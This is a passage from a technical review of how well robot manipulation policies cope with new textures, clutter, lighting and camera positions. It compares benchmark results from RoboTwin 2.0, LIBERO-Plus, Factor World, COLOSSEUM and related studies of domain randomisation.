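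Fast-WAM scored 1.9%. This is close to the 1.6% it would score if it succeeded at its usual rate in the few randomised episodes that keep the default background and failed in all the others. Wang and colleagues tested a model with a separate action module before any training, and even that succeeded in 8.7% of episodes. Nearly all its successes came from nine tasks, such as pressing a stapler or clicking a bell, in which a chance movement can be enough. Untrained PatchWAM, which has no such module, scored 0.6%. The score a policy gets without training therefore depends on its design, and a difference between scores of 2% and 8% is little evidence of a difference in skill.

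The full-data protocol supplies eleven times as many demonstrations as the clean one, which could explain some of the difference in their results, but probably not most of it. Without the extra data, Fast-WAM loses 14 points in clean scenes but 90 in randomised ones, so a general shortage of demonstrations cannot be the main reason for its failure.

PatchWAM's smaller gap needs a different caution. During its clean-only training, Wang and colleagues altered the colours, visual style and frequency content of the images. The policy therefore trained on varied appearances, even though it had no randomised demonstrations. For this reason, Wang and colleagues do not attribute the smaller drop to the model's design. PatchWAM's full-data score also benefited from 2,100 extra demonstrations for seven weak tasks, so its two scores come from training setups that differ more than the standard protocols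 do.

### Why GigaBrain-0.7 shows no drop

GigaBrain-0.7 seems to be a counterexample. After training on clean demonstrations, it scores 66.8% in clean scenes and 67.9% in randomised ones. The 1.1-point difference is within chance error for 5,000 episodes in each setting. In *GigaBrain-0.7*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) present the similar scores as evidence that the policy is robust to visual and environmental changes.

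Their description of the training data suggests another explanation. "Clean" refers only to the final training stage, which used 50 clean demonstrations of each of the 50 tasks. Before that, they had pretrained the model on 37,257 hours of robot and human activity, including 1,454 hours of simulation drawn partly from RoboTwin 2.0. They do not specify which RoboTwin scenes they used, but Chen and colleagues released more than 100,000 trajectories with the benchmark, covering its 50 tasks, and describe them as domain-randomised. GigaBrain-0.7 had therefore probably trained on randomised RoboTwin scenes before the final stage, perhaps on the same tasks as in the test.

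Ye and colleagues do not draw this connection, and they report no version of the model pretrained without RoboTwin, so it remains an inference. Other pretraining data could also have helped, including 20,536 hours from physical robots and 4,153 hours of generated video meant to widen the range of scenes. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how much each source contributed.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that the explanation is at least plausible. They gave two pretrained policies, RDT and π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), further pretraining on 9,600 simulated trajectories from 32 tasks, using clean scenes for one version of each policy and randomised scenes for the other. They then trained both versions on clean demonstrations of new tasks and tested them in randomised scenes. RDT averaged 14.6% after clean pretraining and 24.8% after randomised pretraining, and π0 averaged 24.9%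 and 29.1%. Some of the benefit of varied scenes therefore remained after the final clean training, even on tasks that were not in the pretraining data.

Anyone who requires a visual gap must therefore require it between the test scenes and everything the policy has trained on, including its pretraining data. Ye and colleagues apply this standard elsewhere in the same paper. After adding data from MiMo-Embodied, a set of image-understanding benchmarks, to a later round of pretraining, they declined to count the MiMo score as a held-out result. If randomised RoboTwin scenes were in the pretraining data, the 67.9% should not count as a held-out result either.

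*SeGo-WAM* has a milder form of the problem. Its policy trained only on clean demonstrations, but the frozen encoders that compress its images had trained on both clean and randomised scenes, without action data. The encoders' training could not have taught the policy what to do in a randomised scene, though it may have made their output there more reliable.

PatchWAM does about as well as GigaBrain-0.7 in randomised scenes and scores 25 points more in clean ones, so the lack of a gap between GigaBrain-0.7's clean and randomised scores does not make it the better policy.

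### Randomised scenes change more than the texture

The main objection to using these scores as evidence about textures is that the changes in clutter, lighting and table height could have caused the failures instead.

DP3, a policy in the original 2025 RoboTwin 2.0 tests, shows that this can happen. Its input is a point cloud, a set of 3D positions measured on visible surfaces, instead of an ordinary image. After training on clean demonstrations, its average success fell from 55.2% in clean scenes to 5.0% in randomised ones. It handed over a microphone in every clean episode but in only 3% of randomised ones, and its success at lifting a pot fell from 97% to zero.

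Texture could have contributed to this only if DP3's points carried colour. The standard version of DP3, introduced in 2024, leaves colour out so that the policy depends less on appearance, although its software can include it. If Chen and colleagues used the standard version, a new pattern on the table could not have affected the policy. Even with colour, the pattern would have had little effect, because they attribute part of DP3's success to the clean removal of the background from simulated point clouds. The most likely causes are clutter, which adds points that were absent in training, and table height, which shifts the other points.

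The objection is therefore right that changes other than texture can ruin a policy. A policy that uses camera images can score similarly for a different reason. Diffusion Policy, an image-based method in the same tests, fell from 28.0% to 0.6%, but the two methods' randomised scores do not show whether it failed for the same reason as DP3.

The best reply is a test by Ding and colleagues that changed only the background, in which one policy's success rate fell from 74.9% to 7.6%. For that policy, new textures alone were enough to cause most of a collapse like Fast-WAM's.

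The bundled score cannot show how much each factor contributes, and the contributions do not add up. Suppose new textures alone would cut a policy's successes to 10% of their usual number, clutter alone would cut them to 50%, and the two act independently. Together they would cut successes to 5%. Removing the clutter would raise this only to 10%, while restoring the old textures would raise it to 50%. A second policy with the two sensitivities swapped would also fall to 5%, but its developers would need to fix its sensitivity to clutter instead.

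Experiments that change the training or the policy while keeping the test fixed give some idea of which parts of the bundle matter. *PerturBot* adds distracting objects to the wrist-camera images during training. When training used only clean demonstrations, leaving out this step lowered success from 58.2% to 49.8% in randomised scenes, but only from 73.4% to 72.6% in clean scenes. The added objects are much more like clutter than like a new tabletop, so sensitivity to clutter probably accounts for part of π0.5's gap.

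In *SeGo-WAM*, the action module normally receives features that describe what the objects are and how far away they are, but not the features from which the model reconstructs colours and textures. With this input, the policy succeeded in 55.2% of randomised episodes. Success fell to 45.2% when the researchers added the colour-and-texture features of the current image, and to 40.4% when they also added the predicted features of future images. The test scenes were the same each time, so reliance on appearance lowered success by 10 to 15 points. Even without the added features, the policy did much worse than in clean scenes, where it succeeded in 91.0% of episodes. Some of that 36-point gap may also come from appearance, because the features that identify objects are computed from the colour image. The rest would have to come from clutter, table height and the other changes.

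## The view that visual variety in training closes the gap

After training on RoboTwin's full data, five of the six policies compared above did about as well in randomised scenes as in clean ones. Many researchers conclude from results like this that a policy that fails on a new table because it trained on too few should be trained on more. Once it has trained on enough tables, they argue, a new one is just another variation, and the held-out test shows whether there were enough. These researchers care more about how much the training scenes varied than about how different the test scenes look.

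### Why random textures should lose their influence

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) puts the mechanism in a formula. An image o depends on relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and on irrelevant ones z, such as its texture. Training on randomised scenes minimises

loss = average over x and z of ℓ( o(x, z), y )

where y is the right answer and ℓ is the network's error on that image. If y does not depend on z, training pushes the network towards an output that does not depend on z either.

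In the single-table example from the previous section, a policy that moved to x + w(z − z₀) fitted the demonstrations for every value of w, because the table never changed. The policy's average squared error is w² times the average of (z − z₀)². When the tables vary, that average is no longer zero, so any nonzero w causes errors and training moves w towards zero.

A neural network can depend on the table in more complicated ways. For example, it might move to x + g(z), where g is zero for every training table but not for others. Training on a thousand tables rather than five fixes g at a thousand points rather than five, which leaves much less room for large errors between them. Researchers have to find out by experiment how many tables are enough, because the formula doesn't determine the number.

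### Experiments from 2016 and 2017

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone to avoid collisions using one ordinary camera and no real images. They built nine simulated hallways for training, covered the walls with random textures such as wood, metal, carpet and stone, and placed the lights randomly. Few of the scenes looked realistic. They reasoned that the more widely they varied the simulation, the more likely it was to include the properties of a real hallway.

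To test this, they trained networks to mark which parts of an image were free of obstacles, then scored them on 620 real images from five hallways. One network trained on the nine hallways with fixed textures and lighting, and another on the same hallways with both randomised. The second network did clearly better. It also beat a network trained on a realistic reconstruction of a hallway in one of the two buildings that supplied the test images. All the networks trained on the same number of images, so the advantage did not come from extra data. The experiment does not separate the effect of texture from that of lighting.

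Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave the view its best-known wording in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, writing that with enough variability, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". They trained a network to locate a geometric object on a table. For each training image, the simulator covered every surface with a random plain colour, a gradient between two colours or a checkerboard. This variety made transfer to real photographs possible but did not remove the gap. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on the simulated images it had trained on.

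They also measured how much variety the network needed by keeping the number of training images at 10,000 and changing only the number of texture and lighting combinations. Accuracy on real images fell significantly with fewer than 1,000 combinations. With 1,000 combinations, training on 10,000 images worked about as well as training on 1,000 images, so the extra 9,000, which showed new object positions under repeated textures, added little.

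The figure of 1,000 is not a general threshold. Each combination gave a new texture to every surface in the scene, so the network saw several thousand surface patterns. The network was also a detector that estimated positions rather than a policy that controlled a robot, and the test used real photographs instead of held-out simulated textures.

### A newer comparison with held-out textures

In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on DoorMan, a complete policy for opening doors with a humanoid robot. They first trained a "teacher" policy by reinforcement learning, giving it the door's exact position from the simulator. They then trained a "student" to produce the teacher's actions from camera images. The simulated tests used held-out textures. The table gives percentage success rates for three kinds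 of door, with their average.

| Surfaces in training | Lighting randomised? | Push lever | Pull lever | Push bar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | No | 10.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 11.9 |
| Random plain colours | Yes | 67.5 | 65.8 | 70.0 | 67.8 |
| 10% texture randomisation | No | 58.3 | 50.8 | 76.7 | 61.9 |
| 10% texture randomisation | Yes | 79.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| 100% texture randomisation | No | 73.3 | 55.8 | 76.7 | 68.6 |
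| 100% texture randomisation | Yes | 85.8 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 83.9 |

Plain colours and varied lighting produced most of the gain, raising the average from 12% to 68% on textures the policy had never seen. With lighting randomised, 10% texture randomisation added another 10 points, and increasing it from 10% to 100% added 6 more. If each figure comes from 120 episodes, which would be consistent with the reported decimals, the 6-point gain is only just distinguishable from chance.

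These results fit the view well. Success on held-out textures rises with variety in training, with diminishing returns. The results are also consistent with Tobin and colleagues' claim that the training textures need not look like the test textures, since training with only plain colours and varied lighting produced most of the improvement. But the table has no row for plain colours without varied lighting, so it is unclear how much of that improvement came from the colours and how much from the lighting.

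### Factor World: from 5 training environments to 100

The 2023 study by Xie and colleagues is the most systematic test of this view in simulated manipulation. They used three Factor World tasks: placing a block at a goal, moving a block from one bin to another, and opening a door. They trained policies on 5, 20, 50 or 100 environments, each defined by one set of values for all the factors, such as table texture, lighting and camera position. They repeated each task with five random seeds, then tested the policies on 100 new values of one factor at a time.

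The number of demonstrations stayed at 2,000 for placing the block and 1,000 for each of the other tasks, which separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. A block-placing policy, for example, was trained on 400 demonstrations in each of 5 environments, or 20 in each of 100.

The largest generalisation gap for any factor fell from 0.4 with 5 training environments to below 0.1 with 100. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions, and new table textures about as hard as new table positions. New lighting, distracting objects and backgrounds, including floors, were easier.

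The smaller texture gap may not be due to texture variety alone, because all the factors varied together in training. A policy trained in 100 environments had also trained with more lights, camera positions and clutter. The policies also did worse in their training environments as the number of environments grew, which by itself makes the gap smaller. Xie and colleagues describe that loss as slight, so it could account for only a small part of the gap's fall from 0.4 to under 0.1.

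In the physical half of the study, a mobile robot picked up objects such as a drinks can or a bag of crisps from a cabinet top. The policy had trained on more than 115,000 human demonstrations across 13 skills. It succeeded in 91.7% of trials under training conditions. Success fell to 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting, 80.6% with new distracting objects, 52.8% with new table textures and 45.8% with new camera angles.

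The researchers used the same patterned papers for the backgrounds and the tables, so the patterns cannot explain the difference between 88.9% and 52.8%. A likely explanation is that the policy was least reliable where its training data varied least. The dataset had many backgrounds but only three tables, and its camera angle never changed. The position of the patterned paper could also matter, since a pattern directly under a can makes the can harder to pick out than the same pattern on a wall behind it.

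The percentages match 11 successes in 12 trials for the training conditions, 32 in 36 for backgrounds and 19 in 36 for table textures. The drop for backgrounds could easily be due to chance, but the drop for table textures is unlikely to be.

Xie and colleagues also asked whether the variety had to come from the same task. Only 35.2% of the demonstrations came from the setting of the tests, and the rest showed other activities, such as opening a fridge. A policy trained on the relevant 35.2% alone did about as well under training conditions as one trained on the full dataset, but much worse under most of the changes. When the team cut the mixed dataset to the same number of demonstrations, the resulting policy did about as well as the one trained only on relevant data, except with new distracting objects, where it succeeded in 44.4% of trials and the relevant-only policy in 75.0%. So adding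 demonstrations of other tasks helped, but they were no better than an equal number of relevant ones.

### RoboTwin's pretraining comparison

Developers might be able to supply visual variety once, during pretraining, and have it carry over to new tasks. Chen and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier, which compared policies given extra pretraining on clean scenes, policies given extra pretraining on randomised scenes, and the policies as originally released. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

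| Policy | As released | After clean pretraining | After randomised pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 22.5 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| RDT | 18.8 | 14.6 | 24.8 |

The clean version is the control. Both versions had the same number of extra trajectories, so the difference between them should come from the randomisation. Clean pretraining lowered RDT's success by 4 points. Chen and colleagues express the randomised version's gains over the released policies as relative improvements of 29.3% for π0 and 31.9% for RDT, which are 6.6 and 6.0 points in absolute terms.

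The averages cover only eight tasks, and the results vary greatly between them. With randomised instead of clean pretraining, RDT's success rate at stacking two bowls rose from 8% to 49%. Without that task, RDT's average gain falls from 10 points to 6. π0 improved on five tasks, got worse on two and stayed the same on one. Its average gain of 4 points is about the size of the standard error across tasks, so π0's results alone are weak evidence that randomisation helps. The randomised scenes also varied things other than texture, so even a solid gain could not be attributed to texture alone.

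Under the full-data protocol, policies train on randomised demonstrations of the test tasks and can succeed in more than 90% of randomised episodes. Here the two policies trained on randomised demonstrations of other tasks, and neither reached 30%. Visual variety in other tasks seems to help, but much less than visual variety in the test tasks.

### Reinforcement learning and unseen textures

A different remedy would be to train the policy with reinforcement learning, which exposes it to its own mistakes and might make it less dependent on the scene's appearance. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training by imitation. Both methods started from OpenVLA, an open-weight VLA, and trained it to put an object on a plate. Training varied the scene across 16 table appearances, 16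 objects and many positions.

The imitation experiments used 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, because success levelled off at about that number in trials with up to 64,000. It levelled off in tests with unseen objects and tables as well as in training conditions. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations while keeping the same 16 tables therefore brought little further benefit, as the variety view predicts.

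The visual tests included five unseen tables. In other tests, the researchers laid one of 16 new textures over the camera image, either weakly or strongly. The texture covered either the objects and the robot arm or the whole picture. The results table gives success rates in per cent and the drop from training conditions in percentage points.

| Test | Imitation | Drop | Reinforcement learning | Drop |
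|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | – | 93.8 | – |
| Unseen tables | 71.9 | 6.2 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| Texture over objects and arm, weak | 71.9 | 6.2 | 83.3 | 10.5 |
| Texture over objects and arm, strong | 55.7 | 22.4 | 63.0 | 30.8 |
| Texture over whole image, weak | 70.8 | 7.3 | 85.4 | 8.4 |
| Texture over whole image, strong | 50.5 | 27.6 | 66.7 | 27.1 |

Reinforcement learning gave the higher success rate in every row, but it did not make the policy less sensitive to appearance. On unseen tables, the policy trained by imitation kept 92% of its original success and the one trained by reinforcement learning kept 90%. Results varied by several points between the three training runs of each method, so the two are effectively equal. But when the robot arm started in an unfamiliar pose, imitation succeeded in 33.9% of episodes and reinforcement learning in 79.7%.

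Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that neither method produces visual robustness beyond the randomness built into training, here the 16 tables. Their results fit that idea, but the study didn't test it directly because it never varied the number of tables. Comparing 4, 16 and 64 tables under both methods would test it directly.

A later experiment gives reason to doubt this idea. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of test, also with OpenVLA and 16 training tables. The team found that training a VLA on robot actions damages the visual knowledge it gained from images and text. To limit the damage, they added a second goal to the imitation training that kept the model's internal image features close to those of a separate, frozen vision model. With no more visual variety in the robot data, success rose from 81% to 86% on new scene textures and from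 55% to 67% with a strong texture over the objects and arm.

So varied robot data is not the only way to improve scores on unseen textures. But the frozen vision model had been trained on a large and varied collection of images, and the method draws on what it learned there, so the experiment leaves open whether visual variety must enter the training somewhere. Simply freezing OpenVLA's own image encoder gave success rates of only 1% to 3% in the visual tests.

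### Whether texture variety helps with other changes

Randomising only textures may not produce a policy that also copes with clutter or a moved lamp. The clearest evidence comes from Tobin and colleagues, who trained one detector on the full set of random changes and another without distracting objects, keeping the random textures in both.

| Real test images | Error with all changes in training | Error without distracting objects in training |
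|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 1.3 cm | 1.5 cm |
| With distracting objects | 1.8 cm | 7.2 cm |
| Object partly hidden | 2.4 cm | 7.4 cm |

Training on random textures did not prepare the detector for a second object on the table, and there is little reason to expect that it would. When only the table's texture changes, there is still just one object to find, so the detector does not have to distinguish the target from a distracting object.

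Lighting and texture both change the colours in the image, but varying the lighting in training still helped when textures were already fully randomised. DoorMan's average success was 68.6% without varied lighting and 83.9% with it. The tests may have varied the lighting too, in which case the policy needed practice with both. Otherwise, varied lighting improved performance on new textures, and the effects of the two kinds of variety partly overlap.

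Factor World's physical robot experiments provide some evidence that one kind of visual variety in training can help with another. Randomly cropping the training images, which shifts the scene within the frame, improved success with new table textures as well as new camera angles. Xie and colleagues found the effect on textures surprising. Random changes to brightness, colour and contrast also helped with new table textures, as one would expect.

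### What the variety costs

Adding textures in a simulator costs very little because the software can redraw a recorded demonstration with a new table. *SimScale* (2026), a system for generating simulated training data, produces thousands of trajectories from one human demonstration and randomises their lighting, textures and colours. *SimWeaver* (2026), a simulation system for handling cloth, generates 2,824 usable trajectories a day on eight graphics cards, at about three US cents per trajectory. *SimWeaver* estimates that collecting them on a physical robot would cost about a hundred times as much.

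They also compared the two kinds of data on a physical robot that had to grasp silk. A policy trained on 200 randomised simulated demonstrations succeeded in all 23 trials with a changed texture, while one trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 23 (13%). The first policy had twice as many demonstrations, and they were more varied, so the comparison shows what easily generated simulated data can achieve for a given effort, not the effect of random textures alone.

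Collecting physical data in each new environment takes work, and each one helps less than the last. *RoboPocket* (2026), which presents a phone-based system for collecting demonstrations, cites an earlier finding that performance follows a power law in the variety of the training data, and that adding environments and objects helps far more than adding demonstrations in each scene. To check this pattern, *RoboPocket* collected data in 32 environments with 47 pairs of computer mice and mouse pads, all for one task, arranging a mouse.

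Factor World's results give a rough idea of how the gap would shrink under a power law. Suppose the gap is proportional to N^−a, where N is the number of environments. A fall from 0.4 to 0.1 as N rises from 5 to 100 gives a ≈ 0.46. Halving the gap again, to 0.05, would then take about 450 environments, and halving it once more would take about 2,000. Two data points cannot establish a power law, and the gap at 100 environments was somewhat below 0.1, but the calculation shows why closing the last few percentage points of the gap could be hard on physical robots and still feasible in simulation.

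The amount of variety needed also depends on the camera. *Rethinking Camera Choice* (Xue, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary wrist cameras on robots with fisheye ones, which have a much wider view. Policies with fisheye cameras depended more on the background when they trained in simple scenes, but generalised better than the others after training with enough different backgrounds. A wider view puts more irrelevant surface into each image, but also more landmarks that help the policy locate the gripper. With enough variety in training, the policy can use the landmarks without being misled by the irrelevant surfaces.

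Variety could also lower performance somewhat in familiar scenes, since the policy has to fit more kinds of image. Xie and colleagues suggested that larger models would reduce the slight loss they saw. PatchWAM's RoboTwin scores support this. It did better in clean scenes after training on the full data than after training on clean scenes alone, although the full data also included many more demonstrations.

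### When the held-out test becomes an ordinary one

If a program generates 2,000 wood and stone textures, and a researcher randomly assigns half to training and half to the test, the test images are new to the policy but come from the same process as the training images. The test is an ordinary check for overfitting. It can show that a policy has memorised its training tables, but a good score doesn't show how the policy would perform on surfaces the program would never produce.

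People who hold the variety view can accept this description. They want the training range to be wide enough to include whatever the robot will meet, and they see the test as showing whether the policy has learned that range. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), a theoretical paper, describes how engineers first calibrate a simulator against the physical system so that random variations around the simulator cover that system. A held-out texture cannot check that coverage if it comes from the same generator as the training textures.

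Testing on held-out textures can help engineers decide when to stop adding textures, provided they repeat the test with training sets of different sizes. A single score doesn't show whether success is still rising or has levelled off. If success on held-out textures keeps rising as the training set grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000 textures, the smaller sets had too few. If it levels off at the success rate for training textures, more textures from the same generator will probably not help. If it levels off well below that rate, more such textures are unlikely to close the remaining gap.

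In tests by Liu, Gao and colleagues, the drop in success depended heavily on the kind of novelty. Training included 16 tables, and five new ones lowered success by only 6 to 9 points, while the strong overlays lowered it by 22 to 31. The overlays changed at every step, so a can would flicker between patterns as the arm approached, and nothing in training resembled that. Someone who tested only new tables would have concluded that 16 were nearly enough. But the overlays are unlike any real surface, so a poor score on them may not matter much in a kitchen.

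Real surfaces can also fall outside the training range. Sadeghi and Levine trained their drone in simulated hallways whose walls had random textures, including glass. In a real building, the drone flew into a glass door that reflected the hallway. A new image of glass on a simulated wall would not have tested for this failure, because the drone's difficulty came from the reflection.

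## The view that texture is a minor change compared with others

Adding textures to the training data is worth the effort only if new textures are a serious obstacle, and many researchers doubt that they are. They expect to learn more from a benchmark that moves the camera, starts the arm in a different pose, rearranges the objects or sets a new task. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) call changes of background and lighting "more superficial, low-level visual changes". They argue that a new camera position or starting pose requires the policy to understand the geometry of the scene.

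### Why a moved camera should be harder than a new table

A simple case shows the reasoning. Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table from height h. A bowl at distance x from the point directly below the lens appears at distance u from the centre of the image, where

u = f × x / h

and f is a fixed property of the lens. A policy that trained with the camera at height h₀ can learn to reach to x = u × h₀ / f. If the table changes from oak to tile, u stays the same and the rule still works, provided the policy can still pick out the bowl. If the camera rises to twice the height, u halves, and so does the reach. The policy misses a bowl 20 cm away by 10 cm, even though it located the bowl perfectly in the image.

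A new starting pose causes a different problem, because the demonstrations all begin from nearly the same pose and contain no commands for the first movements from any other. A new task may need a sequence of movements that no demonstration contains.

The weak point of this argument is that it depends on the policy still recognising objects when the texture changes. A policy that can no longer pick out the bowl on a tiled table will fail just as completely as one that reaches to the wrong place.

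### The seven factors of LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus is the largest test of this view. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 variants of the 40 tasks in LIBERO's four ten-task suites, 500 per suite for each of seven factors. They then removed variants that all or most of their trial models could solve, balanced the rest across sub-types, and kept 10,030. Background textures have the fewest remaining variants, 1,076 of the original 2,000. Some change the theme of the scene, for example from a painted wall to a brick one, using a collection of 950 textures. Others change the working surface, such as the tabletop or floor.

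Before settling on the final set, the team tested ten policies trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. The table gives the average drop in success across the ten policies, in percentage points, and the smallest and largest drops for any one policy.

| Factor | Average drop | Smallest | Largest | Variants in final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background textures | 23 | 3 | 65 | 1,076 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 | 50 | 1,537 |
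| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 | 1,142 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 | 61 | 1,525 |
| Image noise, such as blur or fog | 40 | 10 | 70 | 1,601 |
| Robot starting pose | 60 | 45 | 88 | 1,550 |
| Camera position | 62 | 19 | 91 | 1,599 |

Changing background textures lowers success rates the least on average. The pattern is clearest for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that produces actions differently. It succeeded in 97.1% of unchanged episodes and 92.4% of those with new backgrounds, but only 59.7% with new camera positions and 37.2% with new starting poses.

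Two models differ sharply from the averages. OpenVLA itself fell from 76.5% to 25.3% with new backgrounds, and WorldVLA, which learns to predict images as well as actions, fell from 79.1% to 14.5%. New starting poses lowered WorldVLA's score less, to 30.2%.

Scores on the final 10,030 variants differ from these. OpenVLA's background score, for example, is 34.8% on the final set. Removing easy variants should have lowered this score, so the balancing probably raised it. A new policy's score on the final set is therefore not comparable with an old policy's score on the earlier one.

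### Scores of 2026 models

The order is the same after a year of progress, although the differences have narrowed. The table shows success rates in per cent on LIBERO-Plus, with OpenVLA-OFT's result on the final set for comparison.

| Policy | Background | Lighting | Layout | Camera | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3 | 88.7 | 74.2 | 56.4 | 31.9 |
| DIVA | 96.1 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 62.4 | 33.7 |
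| π0.5 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| π0.5 with JevVLA | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 65.6 |
| MCF-Proto | 93.3 | 98.3 | 82.1 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCF-Proto, which predicts each movement relative to a local frame of reference inferred from the current observation, instead of using fixed room coordinates. Its camera and starting-pose scores are far above OpenVLA-OFT's, while its background score is about the same. This fits the geometric argument, since a better way of expressing movements should help most when the geometry changes.

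*DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and added a module to OpenVLA-OFT that weakens the parts of the image that matter least for the instruction. The background score rose by only 2.8 points, compared with 6.0 for the camera score, because OpenVLA-OFT had few background failures left to fix. As one would expect of such a module, it removed a larger share of the background failures (42%) than of the camera failures (14%). When a policy already scores above 90% in a category, the change in points is a poor measure of how much a method helps.

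An overall score can also rise while the background score falls. *JevVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left π0.5 unchanged and added a small network that chooses among the actions π0.5 proposes. Total success rose from 78.6% to 80.2%, with gains in six categories, but successes on the 1,076 background variants fell by 21.

### A large drop may be easy to repair

The size of a drop does not show how hard the problem is to fix. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional trajectories, which they produced by replaying LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and keeping the successful runs. The new scenes varied everything in the benchmark except the starting pose and the position of the target objects, and they shared no textures with the test.

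| Factor | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6 | 92.8 | +37.2 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | +10.7 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | +8.9 |
| Robot starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | +8.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | +4.8 |
| Background textures | 91.0 | 93.9 | +2.9 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | +2.2 |

Of the two changes that looked deepest, camera position improved far more than starting pose when easily produced data was added to training. Camera position went from one of the worst categories to one of the best. The training cameras were only 5 degrees away from the test cameras, so this was an easy form of generalisation, but it shows that the original drop came largely from training with a single viewpoint. The score for starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Replayed actions begin from the recorded pose, so they give no examples of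 starting from another.

The experiment has no control trained for the same 100,000 extra steps on the original data alone. Extra training might therefore explain some of the smaller gains, but it could hardly explain the 37-point gain on camera position.

### Tests of new objects and new tasks

Other benchmarks test whether a policy can handle new objects and tasks, and leave appearance aside. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) train each policy on 7,000 demonstrations of 70 single-arm tasks, then test it separately on new object positions, new examples of familiar objects, new categories of object and new combinations of familiar steps. None of these test suites covers textures on their own.

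π0.5 did best, averaging 52.0% across the suites. It succeeded in 62.8% of episodes on the training tasks, 55.4% with new examples of familiar objects, 46.7% with new combinations and 26.4% with new categories. The score for new positions was 68.6%, higher than for the training tasks, because the suites contain different tasks and their raw scores are not directly comparable.

MESA also records whether a policy that failed its instructed task completed a different one in the same scene. On the training tasks, 87.6% of the tasks that π0.5 completed were the ones it had been told to do. With new categories of object, the figure was 44.1%, so most of the tasks it completed were the wrong ones. Putting a new cloth under familiar objects would not expose that weakness. This strongly supports the view that texture tests leave out much of what people mean by generalisation, though it does not show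 that texture itself is harmless. Wilcox and colleagues list COLOSSEUM, VLABench, RoboCasa365 and VLA-Arena as earlier benchmarks with controlled tests outside the training distribution.

### The ranking depends on the size of each change

There is no common unit for comparing a new tabletop with a new camera position. LIBERO-Plus moves its main camera up to twice as far from the scene, or swings it through 15 to 75 degrees. If a benchmark moved the camera by only a centimetre, the change would not harm performance.

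Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) used gentler camera changes in their benchmark, *THE COLOSSEUM*, shifting cameras by at most about 10 cm along each axis and turning them by at most about 3 degrees. They tested five policies on 20 tasks, varying 14 factors and using 213 textures, and trained four of the policies on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task. They found that distracting objects and changes to the target object's colour and the lighting reduced performance the most. Camera changes hurt policies that work directly from flat images but not PerAct and RVT, which first combine colour and depth images into a three-dimensional scene.

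The finding about flat images is weak evidence, because the two policies that use them succeeded in only about 3% of episodes even when nothing had changed. PerAct and RVT succeeded often enough for their results to be informative. The table averages their published results over all 20 tasks, with 25 episodes per task.

| Change | PerAct success (%) | RVT success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 43.6 |
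| Camera position | 36.3 | 42.2 |
| Wall texture | 33.5 | 46.4 |
| Table colour | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| Lighting colour | 29.1 | 34.0 |
| Distracting objects | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Colour of the target object | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Table texture | 23.2 | 45.2 |

PerAct did worst with a new table texture, losing 11 points, while RVT was unaffected. But when the table was a plain new colour, which is also a new texture, RVT lost 14 points and PerAct only 4. With 500 episodes per cell, chance variation between episodes cannot explain drops of 11 or 14 points, although each policy comes from a single training run.

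Texture's rank therefore varied even between two policies trained on the same tasks. Factor World's simulated results also support this, as new table textures were about as hard there as new table positions. Texture's low rank in LIBERO-Plus depends on that benchmark's choice of changes and policies, and could differ for a robot with fixed cameras and widely varying tables.

### Why the drop from new textures varies so much

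With new textures, the policies discussed so far lost between almost nothing and 67 points, the drop for one world-action model in Ding and colleagues' background test. The ten LIBERO-Plus policies are the best ones to compare for an explanation, because they all trained on LIBERO's demonstrations. The table ranks them by their drop with new backgrounds and shows how each one produces actions. "Tokens" means the model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of action symbols, much as a language model chooses words.

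| Policy | Actions | Unchanged (%) | New backgrounds (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | Continuous | 95.3 | 92.5 | 2.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Continuous | 97.1 | 92.4 | 4.7 |
| RIPT-VLA | Continuous | 97.5 | 90.4 | 7.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | Continuous | 97.6 | 83.6 | 14.0 |
| UniVLA | Tokens | 95.2 | 80.0 | 15.2 |
| π0 | Continuous | 94.2 | 78.5 | 15.7 |
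| π0-FAST | Tokens | 85.5 | 67.7 | 17.8 |
| Nora | Tokens | 87.9 | 50.5 | 37.4 |
| OpenVLA | Tokens | 76.5 | 25.3 | 51.2 |
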